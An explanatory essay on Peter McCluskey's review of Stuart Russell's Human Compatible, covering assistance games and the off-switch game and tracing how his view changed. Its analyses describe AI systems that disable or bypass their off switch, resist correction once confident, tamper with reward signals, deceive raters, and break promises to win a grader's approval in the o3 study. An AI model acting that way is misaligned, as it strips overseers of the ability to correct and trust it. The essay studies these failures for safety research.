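# Peter McCluskey's Review of Stuart Russell's Human Compatible

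## The book, the reviewer and Russell's proposal

In his book *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what humans want and learn it from how humans behave. Peter McCluskey, a stock investor and blogger, reviewed the book on 17 January 2020 in a post titled *Human Compatible* (2020), which he also put on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-running interest in AI risk. He found Russell's argument that such machines would be safe fairly convincing, but doubted that anyone could build them soon enough to compete with less careful designs, and gave the approach "something like a 5% or 10% chance" of being a good solution. In *Corrigibility should be an AI's Only Goal* (2024), he revised that view and wrote that Russell "was mostly on the right track".

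McCluskey has written the Bayesian Investor Blog since at least 2005, with a tagline describing him as a "somewhat libertarian stock market speculator". Much of the blog concerns markets, diet and aging, but he was posting about AI risks by September 2006. In March 2008 he wrote about Steve Omohundro, a researcher who argued that machines with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves. In his review *Our Final Invention* (2014), he complained that James Barrat, whose book of the same name warns of human extinction, showed too little curiosity about why many AI experts disagree. His review *If Anyone Builds It* (2025) covers a later warning by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. McCluskey also took part in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament, a contest run by the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock.

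McCluskey has doubts about whether Russell's design can be built, but he writes as a well-read outsider, not a specialist. In the review he calls himself a "dilettante" on the subject of giving AI systems their objectives, and he ends by referring readers to another reviewer who, "unlike me", does real AI safety research.

Russell is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley. Dihal (2020), in *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, credits him with two major achievements, pioneering inverse reinforcement learning in 1998 and co-writing, with Peter Norvig, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the textbook from which generations of AI researchers have learned. McCluskey had only skimmed the textbook and thought it a bit remote from the work that was getting results. The research on inverse reinforcement learning impressed him more, and was why he considered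 Russell "a moderately good authority on AI".

Viking published the book in October 2019. Its best-known predecessors among popular books on the dangers of advanced AI were Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*. Rohin Shah, then a graduate student at Russell's research center, wrote in his newsletter that Russell saw his book as different because he wanted to explain how existing AI techniques work and to offer a technical solution.

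### The standard model and what is wrong with it

Russell criticizes what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people write down a fixed objective and the machine optimizes it. McCluskey questioned how standard this model is. Shah lists the forms the objective takes in different fields: reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, uses a reward function; search uses a test that picks out the goal; statisticians minimize expected loss; control engineers minimize a cost function; and economists design policies to maximize welfare or profit. Under the standard model, a machine is intelligent to the extent that it achieves its own objectives, but Russell would rather ask how well it achieves ours.

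The objective a machine is given can differ from what people want because people are bad at writing objectives down. In an example from Russell's textbook, a vacuum robot earns reward each time it cleans up dirt, so its best policy is to dump the dirt out and clean it up again, forever. Russell's larger-scale example is the algorithms that select content for social media users. If the objective is clicks, and predictable users click more reliably, then an algorithm can raise its score by making its users more predictable, which in Russell's account means more politically extreme. That last step is an empirical claim about particular platforms, and the general argument doesn't need it, because the vacuum robot is enough to show that a better optimizer can produce worse results when the objective is bad.

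Russell names the difficulty after King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and forgot about his food and his daughter. A machine with the King Midas problem pursues a mistaken guess about what someone wants and also resists correction. Turning it off may not help, because a machine whose fixed objective is to fetch coffee will fail if someone switches it off and therefore has a reason to keep people away from the switch. As Russell puts it, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The argument assumes only that the machine has an objective and enough competence to see what stands in its way, not that it has a survival instinct.

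### Three principles

Russell's proposed replacement has three parts. The machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and its evidence about them ultimately comes from human behavior.

These sentences would not work as a program because they leave "human", "preference" and "behavior" undefined. McCluskey correctly read them as "high-level guidelines for researchers" and warned readers not to treat them as rules that someone could write into an AI. Russell says the same in the book. The principles should therefore be judged by whether researchers can turn them into a precise design. By 2019, Russell and his colleagues had done some of that work in mathematical models.

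### From watching people to helping them

Inverse reinforcement learning is the obvious starting point for the third principle. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behavior that scores well on a given reward function, while inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from a person's behavior, usually by assuming that the person acts optimally or nearly so. Many reward functions fit the same behavior, so an algorithm also needs a rule for choosing among them, or a prior probability for each.

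*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, describes two flaws in having a robot infer a person's reward function and adopt it as its own. First, a robot that learns from someone's morning behavior that they want coffee should want that person to have coffee, not want coffee for itself. Second, the approach assumes that the person acts optimally, but someone who makes coffee efficiently while a robot watches is a poor teacher. The person would teach better by explaining the steps, pointing out the backup supplies and letting the robot ask questions and spoil a cup or two.

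Their model, now called an assistance game, deals with both. It has two players, a human and a robot, and starts with a random draw of a parameter θ, which represents what the human cares about. The human observes θ, but the robot knows only how likely each value was beforehand. At every step, both players see the state of the world, each chooses an action, and they receive the same reward, which depends on the state, the two actions and θ. The world then moves to a new state and the process repeats. The shared reward corresponds to Russell's first principle, the hidden θ to his second, and the robot's reliance on the human's actions as evidence to his third.

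Because the human and the robot share the payoff, the human has a reason to teach, even if she gives up some of that payoff to do it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The human goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. Then the robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

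Suppose θ is 0.51, so that she very slightly prefers paperclips, and the robot initially considers every value of θ equally likely. If she ignored the robot, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.02 to her. A robot that takes this for ordinary optimal behavior concludes that θ is above 0.5, averages the possibilities to 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02 in the demonstration, but the robot infers that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her.

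Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the robot can play optimally while tracking only its probabilities for θ and the current state. That makes the best pair of strategies much easier to compute than in most games where two players see different things, though it can still be very hard. The result assumes that the human and robot coordinate perfectly before play begins, and real people and their machines would have to coordinate some other way.

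### The off-switch game

The same group used a very small assistance game to study shutdown. In the version that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyzed, the robot has one action available and moves first. It can:

- act at once, bypassing the human;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- defer, meaning that it announces the action and waits while she either allows it or switches the robot off.

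She knows what the action is worth to her. The robot doesn't.

A simplified version with two possible values and a fixed error rate shows the robot's incentives. Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability p = 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot defers to a person who never errs, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore does best by its own standards if it leaves her in control of the switch.

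Now let her make the wrong choice with probability e, in either direction. Deferring is then worth

10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e).

Acting at once is worth 10(2p − 1). For p of at least 0.5, deferring beats acting only when e is below 1 − p. (For smaller p the robot's alternative is to switch itself off, and deferring beats that when e is below p.)

| Chance that the action is good (p) | Act at once | Defer, no errors | Defer, 5% errors | Deferring wins if e is below |
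|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 5.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 8.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 | 0.01 |

In the bottom row, a robot that is 99 percent sure of itself does better to ignore a person who is right 95 percent of the time. Sometimes we'd want that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. But the calculation comes out the same when the robot's confidence is misplaced.

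The value of deferring also depends on her decision carrying information. If she errs half the time, her choice is a coin flip, and deferring at p = 0.6 is worth only 1, less than acting. Earlier work on shutdown, by Soares and colleagues in 2015, at best made a machine indifferent between disabling its switch and turning itself off. In the off-switch game, the robot has a reason to keep the switch working, because the person holding it knows something useful.

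The published model is more general. With a human who never errs, the result holds for any belief the robot might have: deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. For a fallible human, the paper uses a bell curve for the robot's belief and makes mistakes rarer as the stakes rise. The probability that she allows an action worth U is 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means a more erratic person. With β at 5, she gets an action worth +10 or −10 wrong about 12 percent of the time, and one worth +1 or −1 about 45 percent of the time. The robot's incentive to defer then comes to

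Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the robot's belief about U. E[π′] measures how strongly the human's decision responds to the action's real value, and Pr(C) is the chance that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot defers when Δ is positive. Greater uncertainty and a more discerning human increase Δ. A strong prior opinion combined with a good chance of being overruled reduces it.

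Making the robot as uncertain as possible would make it useless. In the paper's calculations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Beyond that point, more uncertainty made it defer more and help less, and the loss grew with the number of actions it had to choose from.

It is less clear how far any of this applies to real machines. The game lasts one round, and the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. Shah points out that in a longer game the robot might do better to disable the switch, do nothing for a while, and watch until it understands why the human wanted it off. He doesn't find that outcome especially alarming, since an idle robot wouldn't be a catastrophe. He worries more about a robot that becomes confident in the wrong reward.

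Later work has relaxed other assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) argues that the original assumptions about beliefs and human error were typically unrealistic. It allows for any beliefs and any pattern of error, and finds that the robot's decision depends on just five statistics. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues, including Russell, dropped the assumption that the human knows everything the machine knows. An advanced AI might have vast amounts of private information, and a person can't usefully veto a plan if she can't see its consequences.

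### Why faking the reward would gain nothing

In an aside, McCluskey notes that uncertainty also helps with wireheading, which is a machine's tampering with its own reward signal. If a system's objective is to maximize the number that arrives on its reward channel, the surest way to succeed is to take over the channel. McCluskey reports that Russell avoids this by defining the reward so that the machine can't observe it directly. Hacking the signal then earns no extra "brownie points in heaven".

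In the assistance game, the robot's payoff depends on the world and on θ, and the human reactions it observes are only evidence about that payoff. Suppose a household robot could lock its customer rating at five stars. Dinner would taste the same, so the true reward wouldn't change, and the robot would lose a good way to learn what its owner likes to eat. A robot that foresees this has no reason to tamper with the rating.

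The idea was not unique to Russell. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proposes agents that use the reward signal to learn a utility function instead of maximizing the signal. In both proposals, the protection lasts only as long as the machine treats the signal as evidence. A robot that came to value the five stars for their own sake would be back in the standard model, and McCluskey could not see how a designer using 2020 techniques would prevent that.

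## Can a machine be given the objective Russell wants?

McCluskey's main technical doubt was about how anyone would give a machine Russell's objective. McCluskey wrote that developers knew two ways to give a system an objective. They could show it many concrete examples of the correct result, such as photographs labeled "cat" and "dog" for an image classifier. Or they could specify a reward that a computer can easily measure, such as the score in a video game.

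Neither method suits Russell's objective, which depends on the concept "human" and on what McCluskey called a "preference that is inferred from behavior". No sensor can measure a preference directly, and nobody can label examples of preferences that people haven't shown yet. McCluskey compared the task to teaching a machine about utopia or heaven, and thought it would require a much more sophisticated language for encoding objectives than researchers were then using.

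A machine would need to learn a great deal about the world before "satisfy human preferences" meant anything to it. It might learn the concepts for itself, but McCluskey asked how it could start learning "without already having some sort of (possibly implicit) objective". A learning algorithm changes a system so that it does better at something, and the designer has to choose what that is before the system understands anything. So the first objective can't be Russell's, and there is a risk that the system will keep whatever objective the designer chooses instead.

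### Three ways out

McCluskey suggested three ways around this, all as questions or guesses.

The machine's predictions of what people prefer might stand in for the objective. Developers know how to train a system to predict. McCluskey thought the idea looked "partly right", but he worried about how to tell the machine that the predictions aren't the real objective. A machine that misses this distinction will pursue its current best guess as though it were final.

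He also guessed that someone would need to hard-code many initial guesses about human preferences, because otherwise the machine would have no reason to prefer any action over another. But a guess like "people dislike being hurt" already uses concepts the machine lacks, and it is hard to see how a programmer could write it down for a system that hasn't yet learned what people are.

The designer could instead start with a much easier objective and switch to Russell's once the system understood "human" and "preference". McCluskey asked how hard it would be to identify the right time to switch. The machine will misread its new objective if the switch comes too early, and may be capable enough to protect the old one if it comes too late.

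### King Midas protests

McCluskey used the story of King Midas to show what goes wrong when a prediction becomes the objective. He gave no numbers, but invented ones make the mechanism clearer.

Suppose a machine is 90 percent sure that the king wants everything he touches to turn to gold. The king then protests. If he doesn't want the gold, a protest is 99 percent likely. If he does want it, a protest is 1 percent likely (he might be joking). By Bayes' rule, a machine that has kept its uncertainty now puts the probability that he wants the gold at

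(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) = 0.009 / 0.108 ≈ 0.083.

One protest lowers the machine's probability that the king wants the golden touch from 90 percent to about 8 percent. If the golden touch is worth +10 to a king who wants it and −10 to one who doesn't, its expected value falls from +8 to about −8.3, so the machine's objective leads it to stop.

A machine that started from the same prediction but adopted it as its goal can do the same calculation and reach the same 8 percent. Its objective, however, counts gold and not the king's feelings, so his protest matters to it only as a warning that he may try to interfere. McCluskey wrote that it would "resist learning that the King regrets his new ability". Strictly speaking, it could learn about the regret and carry on, but it has reason to resist anything that would let his regret change its goal.

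Keeping some uncertainty in the hard-coded guesses isn't always enough. If a programmer enters the guess about gold at 99.99 percent, one protest lowers it only to 99 percent, and it takes three independent protests to lower it to about 1 percent. If the programmer leaves out a preference, its probability is zero, and no evidence can raise it.

The results of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues on assistance games hold for any machine whose payoff already depends on the hidden θ. McCluskey objects that in 2020 nobody knew how to build such a machine when θ has to cover everything a person cares about. His objection is to the implementation, not the mathematics, and developments since then can partly test it.

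### Concepts first, goals afterwards

Developers of language models have since done something close to what McCluskey suggested, which was to start with an easy objective and switch later. They first pretrain a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous amount of text. A computer can measure directly how well the model does this, and nobody has to define "human" or "preference". But people constantly write about humans and their preferences, so a model that predicts their writing well learns both concepts.

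Developers train the model to act as an assistant only after pretraining it. They usually train it to imitate good answers and then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they train a reward function on people's ratings of answers and train the model to score well on it. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) call this sequence the dominant way to train general AI assistants. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used the same order in some of its alignment experiments. It took models it had already pretrained and trained them further on synthetic documents, then on chat transcripts.

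McCluskey has said twice that he expected AIs to be given goals before they could understand them. In January 2025 he reviewed Darren McKee's introduction to AI risk, *Uncontrollable*, in a post with the same title. McKee uses Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which tell robots to protect humans, obey them and preserve themselves, to illustrate how an AI's goals could go wrong. McCluskey wrote that five years earlier he had been "pretty concerned" that developers would have to program something like these laws into AIs too immature to understand them. By 2025, he thought some AIs understood the laws better than 90 percent of humans do and still had goals malleable enough for people to instill new ones, though he qualified the point about malleability with "(partly?)". He also had "a few lingering concerns" about how thoroughly anyone could change a system's goal from predicting the next token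 to obeying the laws.

McCluskey returned to the subject in February 2026 in *Claude's Constitution*, about Anthropic's description of the values and behavior it wants from Claude. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, the document is a crucial part of training, though Claude's outputs might not always match it. McCluskey recalled that when he first worried about AI, he thought it "pretty likely" that developers would have to instill an AI's top-level goals before it could understand instructions as well as an adult. He wrote that Anthropic was now trying to instill goals more sophisticated than the average human understands, by what he loosely described as "simply talking to it". He thought the company might be right that this works. He did not know whether the rest of Claude's training would instill goals that conflict with the constitution, and he expected more complex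 goals to be harder to verify.

The half of his objection about concepts has not held up well. Developers found an objective simple enough for a machine that understands nothing, and the machine learned the difficult concepts while pursuing it. The timing of the switch has also been less of a problem than it looked in 2020. Developers switch after pretraining, and in *Corrigibility should be an AI's Only Goal* (December 2024), McCluskey thought pretraining was somewhat less likely than later training to give the machine a conflicting goal.

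But developers don't switch to Russell's objective. In RLHF, the reward is a learned prediction of what raters will approve, and the model learns to maximize it. This is close to McCluskey's idea of using predictions in place of preferences, and it has the problem he saw with that idea. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that raters can be fooled into approving unhelpful answers, which gives the assistant an incentive to deceive them. RLHF also doesn't encourage the assistant to stay uncertain about what a user wants. A model can understand the word "preference" without having anyone's preferences as its goal.

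In the December 2024 post, McCluskey similarly guessed that RLHF tends to "lock in potentially dangerous mistakes". His example was a model trained to avoid depicting violence, which might later resist changing that goal even if its users wanted an accurate account of how a company treats animals.

### How far assistance games have come

We can also test the objection by asking whether anyone has built a machine that plays an assistance game outside a toy problem. Laidlaw and colleagues, including Russell, made major progress on this in 2025. Their game, set in a version of Minecraft, has more than 10^400 possible goals, while earlier work had dealt with fewer than 20.

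A human player sees the blueprint of a house and starts building. The assistant can't see the blueprint, but it can place and break blocks in the same world, and the two share a reward of +1 for every correct change and −1 for every wrong one. When trained with a standard reinforcement learning method, the assistant learned to build little or nothing, because early in training it mostly placed blocks wrongly and lost points.

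The method that worked, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network uses everything that has happened so far to estimate which type of block belongs in each location and to predict what the human will do next. A search procedure then uses both predictions to compare possible actions. The researchers trained the system with a simulated human, which they made by combining planning with imitation of five real players recorded over 18 sessions.

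They then compared assistants on houses not used to train any of them. Below, a human action means the simulated player placing or breaking a block.

| Assistant | Human's actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | none |
| Pretrained to predict human actions | 240 | 2.3% |
| Pretrained, then fine-tuned on an expert helper | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

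Real players rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, against 1.7 for the fine-tuned assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed by how it handled corrections. In one case it had built the walls too tall, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it worked out the right height and broke the others. A machine that had adopted its first guess as its goal would have put the block back.

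This is good evidence that a machine can play a complicated assistance game, but it does little to answer McCluskey. The designers defined a goal as a grid of blocks, drew the houses from an existing dataset, and wrote the scoring rule. The assistant never had to learn what a human is, because the program already designates one. The simulator also contained every blueprint, so the designers could train the network's guesses against the correct answers, and nobody has such answers for what people want in general.

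Language models let researchers drop the fixed list of goals. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) wrote that nobody had applied assistance games to modern language-model agents, because existing versions assumed a fixed goal from a predefined set. But people add to their requests as they talk. Someone might ask for cake ingredients, then say the cake is vanilla and for twelve people, then remember that it can't contain dairy. In their system, a language model generates possible goals in plain English, drops those that no longer fit, and ranks the rest as the conversation goes on. Across shopping, household-robot and coding tasks, at least one version of the system matched or beat agents that didn't track goals, at a somewhat higher cost.

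A small test of their ranking method shows that the difficulty has moved to generating the candidate answers. On 30 multiple-choice questions, the method picked the right answer every time when that answer was guaranteed to be among the candidates. When the language model had to generate the candidates itself, accuracy fell to 33 percent, about the same as for the simpler methods. A possibility missing from the model's candidates creates the same problem as a preference the programmer left out.

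*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest system of this kind, which decides when to ask the user a question. A language model lists several things the user might mean and assesses how well each fits the conversation. The system then simulates answers to a possible question and estimates how much better it could act after hearing them. It asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the trouble of asking. On simulated cooking tasks, where users had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk, it satisfied 56 to 59 percent of those preferences. A model fine-tuned for these tasks satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. The new system needed no extra training, but it had access to examples of other users' preferences. Without them, it satisfied about 50 percent.

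That experiment also used simulated users, and the method has yet to be tested with real people. But the hidden θ is now a sentence in ordinary language, which is much closer to the "more sophisticated language" McCluskey said was missing. The uncertainty comes from a procedure outside the language model. The model keeps whatever goals it got from training, and those don't seem to put much weight on checking what a user means. In a separate question-answering test, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models generally asked for fewer clarifications when set to use more reasoning effort.

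Theory is also advancing in restricted settings. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a human and an assistant to learn to play a repeated version of the game nearly as well as possible. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, note that computing the best strategies during play is intractable in general. They exactly solve a special class of games in which the robot can identify the human's goal in a single step, and they test the method on a simple block-building task.

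### When the grade becomes the goal

The other half of McCluskey's objection, that a stand-in might become the real objective, looks stronger than it did in 2020. The best evidence is *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by the evaluation group Apollo Research and OpenAI. It examines whether reinforcement learning teaches models to pursue the approval of the grader, the automated process that scores their answers, instead of what their developers intended.

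Behavior during training can't show whether a model cares about its grade or about its developers' intentions, because both motives lead to the same behavior when the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers therefore changed what a model believed about the grader. They trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of synthetic documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

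The researchers ran this on versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a single reinforcement learning run. An early version broke its promise 40 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24 percent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

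Tests of coding style showed a similar trend, with the model siding more with the grader across 14 evaluations as training went on. Its behavior changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between users' and developers' preferences and left the grader out, so the training had not simply made it more responsive to what it read. Højmark and colleagues also tested gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model. The standard version shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and a version trained to cheat on tests for reward shifted by 86.

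The o3 run included no safety training, so these numbers don't apply to the model OpenAI released, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. The link to King Midas is also an interpretation of the results, not an argument McCluskey has made. In this comparison, the grader's approval corresponds to the gold. Developers used it as a sign of what they wanted, and the model came to pursue it for its own sake or as a means to something else. The comparison is inexact because a machine fixed on gold keeps making gold whatever anyone says, while these models readily changed their behavior when they learned that the grader would approve of something different. The experiment also didn't test whether they would resist having their goals changed. A model like this could seem easy to correct as long as the people correcting it also control its grades.

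More training may not remove the problem. The usual remedy for a mistaken goal is to add training cases where the stand-in and the real objective lead to different choices, and to reward the right one. Højmark and colleagues explain that this may fail with a model that pursues the grade itself, because it can work out what the new cases reward and score just as well as a model with the intended goal.

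## The odds he gave the proposal, and why he raised them

In his review of *Human Compatible*, McCluskey thought Russell's rules deserved a fair amount of research but gave them only about a 5 or 10 percent chance of turning out to be a good solution. He didn't explain how he reached that figure or what would count as a good solution.

The rules will work only if machines that follow them are safe, people can build such machines, and the machines are ready before less safe rivals. Suppose the first condition has a 70 percent chance of holding, and each of the others has a one in three chance if the ones before it hold. The chance that all three hold is then about 8 percent. These numbers are invented, but they fit what McCluskey wrote. He found Russell "fairly convincing" on safety, and mostly doubted that the approach was easy enough to compete. Someone who put safety at 20 percent and kept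 the other two numbers would get about 2 percent.

### Would the machine keep deferring?

Some people gave much lower odds of safety. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, objects that a machine that defers only because it is uncertain will stop deferring once it has learned enough. MIRI calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

The blogger Scott Alexander explains it with a joke in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). An AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favorite color but doesn't know the color. The humans say it should let them switch it off, since they know something about its goal that it doesn't. The AI asks what their favorite color is. They say red, and it kills them all and makes red paperclips.

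In the off-switch game with equal stakes, a machine that gives its action a 99 percent chance of being good defers only to a person who errs less than 1 percent of the time. A machine that keeps learning can easily reach that level of confidence. Suppose it starts at 60 percent and makes four independent observations, each three times as likely if the action is good as if it is bad. Its estimate rises to 99.2 percent, and it will ignore anyone who errs more than about 0.8 percent of the time.

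A machine that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown before it has learned anything. In the earlier example, deferring at 60 percent confidence to someone who errs 5 percent of the time had an expected value of 5.5. If the machine could disable the switch, watch until it knew the answer, and act only if the action was good, the expected value would be 6, minus whatever it lost by waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that a machine with other sources of information might do this.

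The machine's owner also benefits if it learns the right answer, but it could learn the wrong one after taking away her means of correcting it. In an exchange that Astral Codex Ten published, Russell and Yudkowsky disagreed about how likely this danger is.

Russell replied that a machine could become certain of a terrible objective only if its designers had given every better one a probability of zero. A machine that started with a broad range of possible objectives would ask permission, act cautiously and gradually converge on the right one. Even if the designers had ruled out the exact right one, an objective that gave people 99.9 percent of what they wanted would probably still leave them far better off than their own efforts would.

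Yudkowsky answered that the machine doesn't need to be certain. It will stop investigating when more evidence is no longer worth gathering, and he expected that with any learning rule people currently know how to write, it would still be far from human values at that point. He agreed that a rule for learning preferences is probably much simpler than a full list of them, but if the rule is wrong, the machine won't let anyone change the rule.

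Alexander declined to say who was right. He thought the answer depended on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody could correct.

### One wrong sign

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a simple example of how that could happen. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.) A machine chooses between a risky action and a safe one. The value of the risky action depends on θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability and which only the human knows. In one case out of ten, the programmers have made a sign error, so the machine adds a number it should subtract.

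| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Risky action, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, as the faulty machine calculates it | 2 | 54 |
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |

The faulty machine is uncertain about θ, as Russell recommends, but it rates the risky action higher whatever θ is. Nothing the human tells it about θ can change its decision. It makes her lose 50 in 5 percent of games, and she can never gain more than 2 in the others, so she loses on average however she plays.

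Adding a shutdown command doesn't help if the machine decides whether to obey it. If the programmers hard-code obedience, she can come out ahead, with an average of 0.9. But a faulty machine will bypass the point where the command works if it can, and she loses again.

Russell's reply to Yudkowsky also applies here, because the faulty machine gives no probability to the correct formula. Carey had already answered that reply in the paper, arguing that a machine would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter to be safe in this way, and that nobody can do exact calculations over all possible worlds and values. Hadfield-Menell made a similar point about the technology of the time on the podcast AXRP (2021). He called assistance games "first and foremost" an analytical tool, and said that building a current system as the solution to one would not meaningfully reduce existential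 risk on its own, because existing methods couldn't track the right kinds of uncertainty.

Russell's group had also argued that some disobedience is desirable. In a 2017 paper, Milli and colleagues, including Russell, proved that a machine with the right beliefs about a person's preferences doesn't hurt her on average by departing from her suggestions. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether this behavior is "a feature" or "a bug". Carey objects that the proof doesn't cover a machine whose beliefs are wrong.

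Milli and colleagues proposed a safeguard in which the machine obeys for a trial period, then obeys permanently if it can't predict the person's orders by the end. Carey describes a machine that can't tell two actions apart and would pass this test perfectly, then keep doing the wrong one.

Carey did not reject assistance games altogether. He wanted a small shutdown module that programmers could verify separately and that the machine had no reason to remove. He thought it "quite feasible" to describe such a system within Russell's framework.

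Later work found that a machine may bypass a person even when nobody has made a mistake. Garber and colleagues, who cite Carey, give the example of an assistant that helps someone delete files. The user knows which of two operating systems she has, and the assistant knows which one its code was written for. Old code fails harmlessly on the new system, but new code crashes the old one. The assistant does best if it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, which gives an average payoff of 1.75, compared with 1 if it always asks. They also found cases where giving the human more information makes the assistant defer less.

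Bypassing the person with the files leaves them better off. In general, though, the benefit of deferring can be so small that a minor flaw cancels it. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adapts Russell's example of a robot deciding whether to book an expensive hotel. The robot's estimate of the booking's value to its owner ranges from −10 to 90, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. If the robot mistakes a yes for a no, or a no for a yes, more than about 1.2 percent of the time, it does better on average by booking without asking.

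Neth also questions whether the robot would value the answer. The theorem that free information never hurts applies to an agent that maximizes expected utility and is certain it will update its beliefs correctly. Exact updating is computationally intractable, so a realistic machine should have some doubt about its own updating, and that doubt can make it rational to refuse free information.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) supports Russell's claim that uncertainty is necessary, although the objections show that it isn't enough. If the human makes mistakes, a machine with no uncertainty will disable its off switch.

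McCluskey was therefore generous on safety, though his claim was limited. He wrote that AIs "designed according to [Russell's] rules" would be relatively safe, and an AI with a sign error arguably doesn't follow those rules. But if safety depends on getting every important detail right, the second condition, that someone can build such an AI, becomes harder to meet.

### Drexler's rival approach

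McCluskey also thought a different approach, Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), might arrive first. In CAIS, advanced AI comes from many components with narrow, short-term goals instead of one general agent. McCluskey discussed it in *Drexler on AI Risk* (2019), a year before he reviewed Russell.

Drexler's main example is Google's translation software, which has no goal beyond translating the next piece of text. It could learn far more about the world without acquiring any goal about what happens afterwards. For a task as broad as curing cancer, people would use AI to help divide the work into smaller tasks, and would reject any task they couldn't evaluate. Without this check, an AI might misjudge what people would approve of and choose something like uploading patients' minds. McCluskey guessed that the checking would delay a cure by hours to months, and that most people would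 accept the delay.

Drexler's CAIS doesn't require anyone to encode "human preferences" as a goal. McCluskey thought CAIS was close enough to normal software development that developers could attempt it without much work, while Russell's rules would probably need "a fairly large detour" from the default path to human-level AI. So if CAIS was a good way to reach human-level AI, he expected developers to implement it sooner than Russell's approach.

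In the 2019 post, McCluskey was "around 50% confident" that CAIS plus a normal degree of vigilance by developers would be enough to avoid a global catastrophe from AI. This estimate and the 5 or 10 percent he gave Russell's rules measure different things, so they don't show that he thought CAIS was five or ten times better. The 50 percent is the chance that the world avoids catastrophe if developers carry on more or less as they were with normal care, and it includes worlds where AI turns out to be less dangerous than he feared. For Russell's rules, he was estimating the chance that one specific and unusual design would turn out to be a good solution, which also required someone to build it in time, and the rules might never have been needed if CAIS had worked well.

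McCluskey wrote that if developers had to give their systems broad goals to compete, that would show that the risks were high and that something was wrong with Drexler's account of CAIS. Companies have since built general agents, and in *Corrigibility should be an AI's Only Goal* (December 2024) McCluskey wrote that competition seemed to be pushing them to give AIs long-term goals. He still thought that short-term goals might be safer, and he did not revisit his 50 percent estimate.

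### The reversal

In that post, dated 29 December 2024, McCluskey wrote that he had been "rather skeptical" of Russell five years earlier but had now "updated significantly" to believe that Russell was mostly on the right track. He changed his mind because Max Harms had explained the key ideas in more detail and because AI capabilities had developed in an order that surprised him.

Harms is a MIRI researcher, though he wrote his account independently of the institute. In *0. CAST*, which opens a series of posts from June 2024, he proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal. The AI should treat itself as a flawed tool and help its principal (the person or group it answers to) find and fix its flaws. Harms thinks obedience, caution, openness and willingness to shut down all follow from this fairly simple idea.

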